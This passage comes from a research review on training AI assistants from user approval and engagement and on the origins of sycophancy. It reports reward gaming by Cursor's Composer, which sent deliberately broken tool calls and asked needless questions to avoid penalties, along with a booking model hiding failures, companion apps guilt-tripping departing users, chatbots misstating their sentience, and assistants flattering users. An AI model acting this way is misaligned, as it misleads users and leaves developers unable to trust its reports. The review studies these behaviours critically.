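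OpenAI's staff complained that HH had the opposite problem and was too eager to keep people talking. Training on approval therefore doesn't push every assistant toward the same style. What a model learns depends partly on when people give feedback and what usually accompanies it.

The experiment did not measure factual accuracy, so it provides little evidence about honesty. But Han and colleagues found that the heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering out training examples that penalised such refusals barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

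In Han and colleagues' experiment, a gain in predicted hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, though they did not test this. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

### A coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor updates its coding assistant, Composer, from user reactions much faster than the other two companies update their products. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from users' sessions with the current version. They turn users' reactions into rewards, use those to adjust the model, and run a set of coding tests on it. If it hasn't become noticeably worse, they release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a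 day.

The speed lets the model learn almost entirely from reactions to its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would make the model more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

The gains mentioned earlier, 2.28% more kept edits and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, come from an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Cursor doesn't report the starting rates. Composer's response time also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

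Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without writing better code. One involved tool calls, the commands it sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by sending invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

An example with invented figures shows why this worked. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer completes a task 30% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 on average, while breaking the command scores 0. Breaking the command scores higher on any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

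Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In the example, breaking the command now scores −1, so even a poor attempt scores higher. The original rule left out broken commands, much as a satisfaction survey leaves out callers who hang up before it starts.

Composer learned to exploit the other loophole by asking the user for clarification instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept asking more questions from ever becoming a disadvantage, and that without a correction the model would have made fewer and fewer edits.

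This was harder to repair, because questions are often useful. If a programmer asks Composer to delete the old login page and there are two, it should ask which one. A penalty for every question would teach it to guess. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, then changed the reward to keep that rate stable, though the company doesn't explain exactly how.

Neither behaviour required a false statement, but both could mislead the user. A broken command looks like a technical fault, and an unnecessary question makes the request seem unclear. The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained also hid failures by asking questions. In each case, the honest reply would have been that the model couldn't do the task or wasn't sure how.

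Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is harder to hide in a live product, because real users are trying to get something done. They describe each attempt as a bug report that helps them improve the training. Their argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a question can see that the edit is missing, and Cursor can count the model's edits. When ChatGPT praised a bad business idea, some users recognised the flattery, but anyone who believed the praise had no reason to report it.

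## Does optimizing for return visits and time spent do the same?

A user who believes a flattering answer has no reason to click thumbs-down, but may stop using the assistant if the advice turns out badly. Engagement signals, which don't require users to judge answers, might therefore reveal mistakes that approval signals miss.

People return to an assistant for many reasons. Suppose three people open the same one every evening. One is learning Spanish and making progress, another opens it out of habit while waiting for a bus, and the third is worried about a mole and no longer feels reassured by last night's answer. Anyone who uses return visits to measure satisfaction would count all three as satisfied.

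### What companies take a return visit to mean

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also has a financial interest in return visits. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as part of the company's growth.

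Some evidence supports the argument that returning users have found something useful. *MATRI* (2026) describes a randomized comparison of two versions of an assistant for maternal health. One version looked up relevant passages before answering, and the other was built around recognising the intent of a message. About the same number of people started using each, but active users of the first sent an average of 5.3 substantive messages, compared with 3.6 for the second, and were more likely to come back. The most likely explanation is that the first version could help with more questions, though the number of messages doesn't show whether its answers were right.

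Search engines offer a similar check. Some people leave a results page without clicking because the page has already answered their question, which researchers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) compares the number of sessions per user with an estimate of success that accounts for good abandonment. The two moved in the same direction in seven of 12 experiments and in opposite directions in one. The other four were inconclusive. The paper cautions that this agreement does not prove that either measures satisfaction.

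In customer support, a return visit often means that the problem wasn't solved. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a test comparing a trained AI agent with a company's scripted bot. Conversations with the AI agent had 48% fewer messages, and the share of customers who contacted support again within 24 hours fell from 25.6% to 21.9%. The average customer satisfaction score was slightly lower. A company that chose between the two based on engagement would have kept the scripted bot, and a company that looked only at satisfaction might have done the same.

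### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how use can rise while users become worse off, even if the company wants only to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

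In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and what the considered side wants counts as the user's welfare. The model describes feeds of posts or videos, but it also fits a chat in which each reply ends with a teaser for another tip. Four numbers matter:

- v is the value of each reply while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else they could do in that time.
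- q is the chance, after each reply, that they still want more.
- p is the chance that a reply tempts them to continue whether or not they want more.

The formulas for an average session are

replies read = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps them. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

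| Version of the assistant | q | p | Replies read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teasers | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mild teasers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong teasers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Stronger still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| No teasers, more interesting replies | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Strong teasers and more interesting replies both raise use from five replies to nine, but teasers cut the user's welfare from 5 to 1, while more interesting replies raise it to 9. A company that sees only session length cannot tell the two apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the setting that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit. As the company raises p, engagement climbs steadily to that point, then collapses because the user quits altogether.

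In this model, return visits are more informative than session length because the user's considered side decides whether to open the product. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, since they would return whether they expected a welfare of 1 or 5.

The model also assumes that users know what the replies are worth. If many of the replies are false, so that each is really worth 0.5, the user loses 2.5 per session even without teasers. They will keep coming back as long as they believe the replies are worth 2.

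### What feeds ranked by engagement show people

Social media companies have optimized for engagement for much longer than AI companies have. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. In February of that year, Milli, Carroll and colleagues had tested the ranking with 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said what they thought of each tweet without knowing which list it came from.

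Tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24) than tweets from the chronological list. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall (by 0.06), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological list (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

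Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets in each person's feed by what that person said they wanted. The new lists contained less anger, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So ranking by what people say they want can reduce anger while showing them more of what they already agree with.

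The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. It also did not measure whether the tweets were true. A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts people have written, whereas a chatbot trained on engagement could learn to write its own.

### Chatbots chosen for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment on chatbots. The researchers used a small, now long-outdated model on Chai, an app where people talk to fictional characters. They trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies (best-of-N sampling), without retraining the chatbot itself.

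When the reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, conversations became 23.6% longer and 12.1% more users were still active after 30 days. When it predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, conversations became only 3.6% longer, but retention rose by 24.7%. Avoiding replies that users rejected thus brought back more users than prolonging conversations did, so different measures of engagement can favour quite different behaviour.

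The signals also depend on things unrelated to content. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%. They did not measure accuracy, since the aim was entertainment.

Meta had a similar aim for its chat characters. Nie and colleagues found that seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The characters also became better at following instructions, so raising engagement didn't worsen every other quality. But trained raters still supplied the main reward. Meta used a prediction of whether the user would continue within ten minutes only to help select training examples.

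*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) comes closer to measuring engagement and benefit together. In a live test, a chatbot trained on a combination of behavioural signals raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points. Total time in conversation did not change. The share of sessions in which the user gained some insight rose from 3.71% to 3.94%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

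### Appeals to users who say goodbye

A company that wants longer sessions has an obvious opportunity to exploit when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps after short chats in which GPT-4o played the user. In five apps, an average of 37.4% of responses used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to make the user stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this.

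The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
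|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer, and much of the effect came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go, in messages that an engagement metric would have counted as successes.

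The curiosity hook is the most worrying result for a developer who relies on such metrics. It kept people longest and, unlike begging and grabbing, did not make them more likely to say they would quit. Even a company that tracked later departures might therefore see no reason to remove it.

De Freitas and colleagues classified these replies as manipulative rather than false, although a chatbot has no basis for saying "I exist solely for you." The audit does not show that training on engagement produced the replies. Chai's developers had published a method for increasing engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. A model could also have learned this behavior from fiction, where clingy characters are common.

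*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) links engagement to false statements more directly. In the logs it analyses, conversations lasted longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. Such claims may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to ask a chatbot whether it is conscious, and so prompt such claims.

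### Whether an engagement reward makes models less truthful

No published study appears to isolate the effect of an engagement reward on truthfulness. Researchers would have to train copies of one model equally hard on return visits and on some other reward, then ask them the same factual questions, controlling for tone and length. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training for warmth alone can cause errors, so if the engagement-trained model became warmer and less accurate, the errors could come from its warmth rather than from the reward favouring falsehoods.

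The closest experiment uses votes on the discussion site Reddit. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They used it to train six small, older models, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations, then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

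After training on ordinary prompts, all six models scored lower for truthfulness. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most one percentage point, which suggests they had not simply forgotten facts. Five of the six became slightly less sycophantic, though this result was not statistically significant. A model that learns from many people's votes may pick up popular misconceptions without becoming more inclined to agree with the person asking.

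According to the paper's summary, factuality fell in every condition, but the results are mixed. Of the six models trained on Reddit conversations, three became less truthful and three became more truthful. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a different reward. A vote is a stranger's approval of a comment, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about return visits or time spent. El and Zou also described their reward for social media posts as engagement, but it too was a choice between posts rather than a measure of use.

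### How the two signals compare

| | Thumbs-up or vote | Return visits and time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually seconds | Minutes to weeks |
| Noise | Few people click, and those who do are unusual | Every user counts, but habit, need and speed affect the result |
| Easy ways to game it | Agree, praise, sound certain | Tease, leave answers unfinished, discourage goodbyes |
| Errors it can reveal | Those the user notices at once | Also those the user discovers before deciding whether to return |

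Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a traveller that they don't need a visa. The traveller may click thumbs-up straight away, then learn the truth at the airport and never use the assistant again. Only the failure to return reflects the mistake, but the traveller may have asked 40 other questions that month, and the developer can't tell from the record which answer drove them away. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem. They argue that developers train on quicker substitutes, including engagement, because long-term outcomes are slow and hard to observe.

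Optimizing for time spent can even reward mistakes. If an assistant gives someone a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, they may send five more messages trying to fix it. Optimizing for return visits is less likely to reward this, because a frustrated user can try another product next time if switching is easy.

Engagement data can be plentiful and still imprecise. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of adjusting the instructions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to get more users to return the next day. Each round tested several versions for about 48 hours and kept the best. The measured gains combine to a 29.4% increase in next-day returns, but according to the paper this figure is inflated, because the best version in each round probably scored well partly by chance. Across the whole product, next-day returns rose by 13.7% over the same period, and other changes to the app may have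 contributed.

The same behaviour can raise both approval and return visits, so developers can't always use one to check the other. OpenAI's HH version of GPT-4o got more approval and more daily return visits than the other versions tested, and its flattery may have increased both.

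## How much of assistants' sycophancy comes from approval feedback?

OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for GPT-4o's flattery, and many researchers trace sycophancy in general to training on people's preferences. But most of them studied finished models, so they couldn't tell when the behaviour appeared. That requires copies of a model from before and after each stage of training. Two groups tested such copies in 2026 and found that small open models were already quite sycophantic before any preference training. Other researchers have identified causes that don't require users to reward agreement.

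### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The developers of these models published a copy from each stage and most of the training data. The researchers gave every copy three tests:

- **SycEval** asks questions about mathematics and medicine. A simulated user argues for a wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented study. Half of these arguments accompany the question and half follow the model's reply. The score is how often a model that was right changes to a wrong answer.
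- **The opinion test** has a user describe their views on philosophy, politics or language research, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** uses requests for advice, forum posts by people who behaved badly, and statements that rest on an assumption. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the assumption.

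| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
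| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the other five, the score fell or stayed the same.

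The 92% figure can make preference training look less important than it was. It comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, where preference training raised the score from 84.8% to 92.0%. But the model sided with users 72.1% of the time before it had any training as an assistant. Preference training therefore accounts for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained by the end of that stage, or more than a third.

### Changes that the averages hide

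OLMo 3 is the main exception. Preference training raised its score on all three tests, and the largest later increase came in the final stage, when its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. That stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depend on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. There is no obvious reason why such rewards would make a model agree with users about politics. But the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that, for a sibling model that reasons before answering, this stage also used a language model as a judge and included general chat prompts. If the developers trained the tested model in the same way, the judge may have favoured agreement.

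The ELEPHANT averages also leave out some large effects of preference training, not all of which made the models more sycophantic. When replying to forum writers who had behaved badly, OLMo 3 avoided direct guidance 18 points more often after preference training, and Tülu 3 did so 16 points more often. But OLMo 3 also became 17 points less likely to accept the writer's framing. When SmolLM3 had to give a one-word verdict, it cleared 82% of these writers before preference training and 54% afterwards, though it also more often failed to give a verdict.

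### Which training examples look sycophantic

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They recorded each final model's internal activity on 450 opinion questions, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference gave a pattern associated with agreement. To check this pattern, they strengthened it while each model answered 20 new prompts. An AI judge's sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but hardly changed for OLMo 3.

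They then measured how strongly the training examples activated this pattern. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored similarly on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning.

This is the weaker part of the study. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school math problems. In one problem, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the answer contains no flattery. High-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people, so the scores may partly reflect tone or subject.

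Counting examples also understates what preference data can do. In preference training, a model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers activated the pattern more strongly in all three families. At least by this measure, the data pushed the models towards agreement, though their behaviour often didn't shift that way.

### Preferences that no user expressed

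The preferences in these models' training data mostly came from other models. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that GPT-4o compared the answers. SmolLM3's developers reused the Tülu 3 data and added pairs of answers from a large and a very small model. OLMo 3's developers also paired answers from strong and weak models, treating the strong model's answer as the better one, and added preferences from an AI judge. Some prompts came from real users, but none of the preference data described in these sources consists of live thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks.

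The study therefore shows that preference training need not add much sycophancy when the preferences come from AI judges or from pairing strong models with weak ones, but not what happens when they come from users. The optimization pressure was also probably modest, since each model went through its preference data only once.

People's preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, through the answers they imitated. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek R1, for instance, wrote the answers to the chat prompts for OLMo 3's sibling. If a large model has learned to please its raters, a small one that copies its answers may pick up the habit during supervised fine-tuning, and in a stage-by-stage test, the habit would seem to come from that stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence.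 But it does not easily explain why all three models took the user's side on more than 70% of opinion questions before any fine-tuning.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

A model may change its answers less often because it gives users' claims less weight, or because it was surer of its answers to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these explanations using multiple-choice questions and 13 copies of models from five families. They measured

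lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The suggested answer can overtake the model's own only if the user's claim pushes the model by at least the original lead. Suppose an early copy of a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggestion 20%, a lead of 1.1 (the natural log of 60/20). A later copy gives them 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. If the user's claim pushes the early copy by 1.5 and the later one by 3, only the early copy changes its answer, although the claim moved the later copy twice as far.

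The researchers found that post-training made the typical lead two to 20 times as large. A falling rate of changed answers, like the one in SycEval for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, may therefore mean that a model has become more confident rather than less easily influenced. That confidence would also make the model harder to correct when it is wrong.

Yao and colleagues also found that deferring to a claim that accompanies the question has a different origin from giving in to an objection. Pre-trained models already deferred to claims and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training rarely changed this order. In ten comparisons of suggestions, repeated across model families and datasets, the same suggestion was stronger in both the pre-trained and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this deference isn't social, since merely mentioning that one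 of the options was B had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing B.

The tendency to give in to objections mostly appeared after pre-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pre-trained models that could be tested usually kept their answers, and every later version gave in more often. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6 to 52% of those they held most firmly. Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52% when the user included the same sentence with the question.

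This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after that stage, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, it increased at every training stage.

These results seem to conflict with SycEval, where the pre-trained models were the easiest to sway. But SycEval combines claims that accompany the question with later objections, always proposes a specific wrong answer, and doesn't account for how firmly the model held its own answer. Such differences in method also help explain why earlier studies traced sycophancy to different stages of training. Yao and colleagues looked only at the answer letter a model chose, and most of their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

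### Deference as ordinary updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when a model changes its answer after a user disagrees, it is often treating the disagreement like any other new information, but giving it too much weight. The change may therefore not come from a tendency to please the user. Shapira also co-wrote the proof that preference training can amplify sycophancy.

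One study tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models had answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often when the prompt said that the source had usually been right before. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. Still, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so users did have some special influence.

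The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please the reader. It is weaker evidence about how the models acquired the behaviour, because training that rewards agreement could produce a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

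If models defer because they treat suggestions as evidence, reducing deference may also make them ignore good information. In a comparison where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from users and 98% of those from reliable sources, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Instructions not to be sycophantic also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

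Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 internal numbers, out of the models' billions, that contributed to agreement with users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their general ability, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The change had no consistent effect on how much the models flattered users' work or validated their moral views, so this explanation covers only disagreements about facts.

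### Judges that reward supportiveness

Developers often have a language model grade answers using a written rubric that lists what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric based on an apparently good value could teach inappropriate agreement. They chose 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the rubrics. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

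For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the copies trained to emphasise the values and 36.9% in those trained to favour the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was only 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. It was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

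These figures probably overstate how much a typical rubric matters. The researchers searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, while 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so emphasising the selected values added only about two points. Still, the experiment shows that a company that stopped using people's votes could still write a preference for agreement into its own grading instructions.

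### Profiles placed before the question

Information about the user can also make assistants more sycophantic, without further training. Many products store facts about users and insert them before a question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. Placing a matching profile immediately before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

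Adding someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from just having a profile. Conversation about a person's life also raised inappropriate agreement, by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that person wasn't the user. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 points. When such a conversation came between the profile and the question, the two together raised inappropriate agreement by 2.4 points.

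These effects were measured on difficult test messages from invented people, so they aren't estimates for everyday use. They also don't rule out approval as a deeper cause, since earlier training may have taught the models to adapt to the people they talk to. But they show that a company could change how agreeable its assistant is by changing what the assistant remembers.

### An assistant that avoids being checked

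Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that a company could have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic even if nobody rewarded agreement. In their model, the assistant is less reliable on the user's topic than the company advertises. The user doesn't know this and judges the assistant's reliability from its answers. The company decides in advance how the assistant will turn what it knows into an answer, to make it look as reliable as advertised.

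Suppose a user expects a visa to take 50 days, but the assistant's evidence points to 20. An honest assistant weights its evidence by how good it is. If the evidence deserves a weight of 0.3, the honest answer is 50 − 0.3 × 30, or 41 days. An assistant as reliable as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 0.97 and answer 21. Because more reliable assistants tend to give answers further from what the user expected, such answers look like a sign of reliability, which gives the weaker assistant a reason to exaggerate by answering below 41 days.

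With those weights, the paper's formulas give these answers:

| How often users check answers | Best answer for the company |
|---|---|
| Never | 34 days |
| A quarter of the time | 39 days |
| Always | 40 days |

Checking discourages exaggeration but never quite removes it. If users accept answers that match their expectations and check the ones that surprise them, the company may do better when the assistant leans towards the user's expectation of 50. Answers near 50 then attract fewer checks, and a check hurts the weaker assistant even when it has been honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In the paper's numerical example, no answer has more than a 25% chance of being checked, but for about 85% of its assessments, the assistant gives an answer closer to the user's view than its evidence supports.

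The theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It should fade where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised. It should also fade where the assistant has almost no information, because it then has to exaggerate to look well informed. Cheng and Reshidi don't test these predictions on real assistants, and they assume that users know the company's answering policy, which few do.

Still, approval feedback could create a similar incentive without any deliberate policy, because users tend not to give a thumbs-down to errors they already believe. Complaints tend to miss similar errors in Prendergast's model of officials.

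### How these findings fit with the case against approval

Together, these studies show that sycophancy can arise without approval feedback. Models agree with users' opinions before anyone has rated their answers, and a grading rubric or a user profile can increase inappropriate agreement without any ratings. A company would therefore still have a sycophancy problem if it stopped training on thumbs-up clicks.

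But the findings don't contradict the theory that approval feedback amplifies sycophancy. The theory also allows for decreases like those in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 when the reward favours correction. It takes the initial sycophancy as given, which pre-training and supervised fine-tuning help explain.

The findings also do not contradict the experiments in which models trained on simulated users' approval learned to hide failed bookings or claim that products had features they might lack. The three benchmarks measure agreement, validation and reluctance to give direct advice, not whether a model reports its work truthfully or admits that it lacks information. Preference training could make a model less honest in these ways without changing its sycophancy score.

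The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much sycophancy comes from approval feedback. To estimate one, researchers would need to train copies of the same fine-tuned model equally hard on users' votes, AI judges' choices and verified answers, then give every copy the same tests. Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest so far, but it varied the weight on approval rather than the source of reward.

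## Can better questions, raters and timing make human feedback reward accuracy?

Nobody can yet say how much sycophancy comes from approval feedback, but a company that trains on feedback can choose how to collect and process it. It can wait until users know how things turned out, ask someone other than the user, ask a different question, combine people's opinions differently, or investigate complaints before training on them.

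The best test of any such change would compare copies of a model that differ only in the feedback used to train them. Researchers have come close to this for ratings given in hindsight and for peer prediction, which scores people's answers against one another. Most of the evidence for the other changes comes from shops, call centres and social media.

### Waiting for the consequences

If an airline agent falsely promises a refund, the traveller may give the agent a ten that afternoon but would give a one after waiting three weeks for the money. First-call resolution, which measures whether a problem is solved without a second call, partly captures this failure because the company can count the traveller's next call against the first agent. But it misses callers who give up or never discover the mistake. At the Air Force Academy, students' marks in later courses revealed what student ratings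 had missed about calculus professors, but only because the academy makes every student take those courses.

Waiting to see how advice turns out before rating it is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to get better ratings would be hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. They argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their own prediction of how things will go, which the assistant can influence. If a separate model supplies the outcome without reading the assistant's answer, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if that model gets some outcomes wrong.

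Their main experiment is set in a shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the customer has to ask the assistant about the products' features. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none. A customer who buys a product then learns whether it meets their requirement before an evaluator chooses the better of two such conversations. One assistant learns from these choices, and another learns from choices made before anyone sees the outcome. A single large Llama model plays the customer, simulates the outcomes and evaluates the conversations.

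The researchers measured how well each customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise,

true utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

If two televisions have the required resolution and cost $1,000 and $1,250, buying the more expensive one gives a true utility of 0.8. When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, user satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, both rose.

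The researchers then had 200 people shop with the finished assistants, rating them from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

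The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that used them to choose between the assistants could easily have released the worse one.

Training used simulated feedback, and participants shopped to meet assigned requirements and read pre-written replies. The task suits the method unusually well, because the product table contains the truth and a purchase quickly reveals it. On a general set of tests, hindsight training raised the average score for avoiding invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

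Hindsight can also fail to expose bad advice. Customers who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant could talk someone out of a good product without anyone noticing. The booking model that discouraged people from travelling exploited a similar gap. Hindsight misleads a user who took antibiotics for a cold, because the cold ends either way. A simulation could show that it would have ended just as soon without the tablets, but only if the simulator already has this information.

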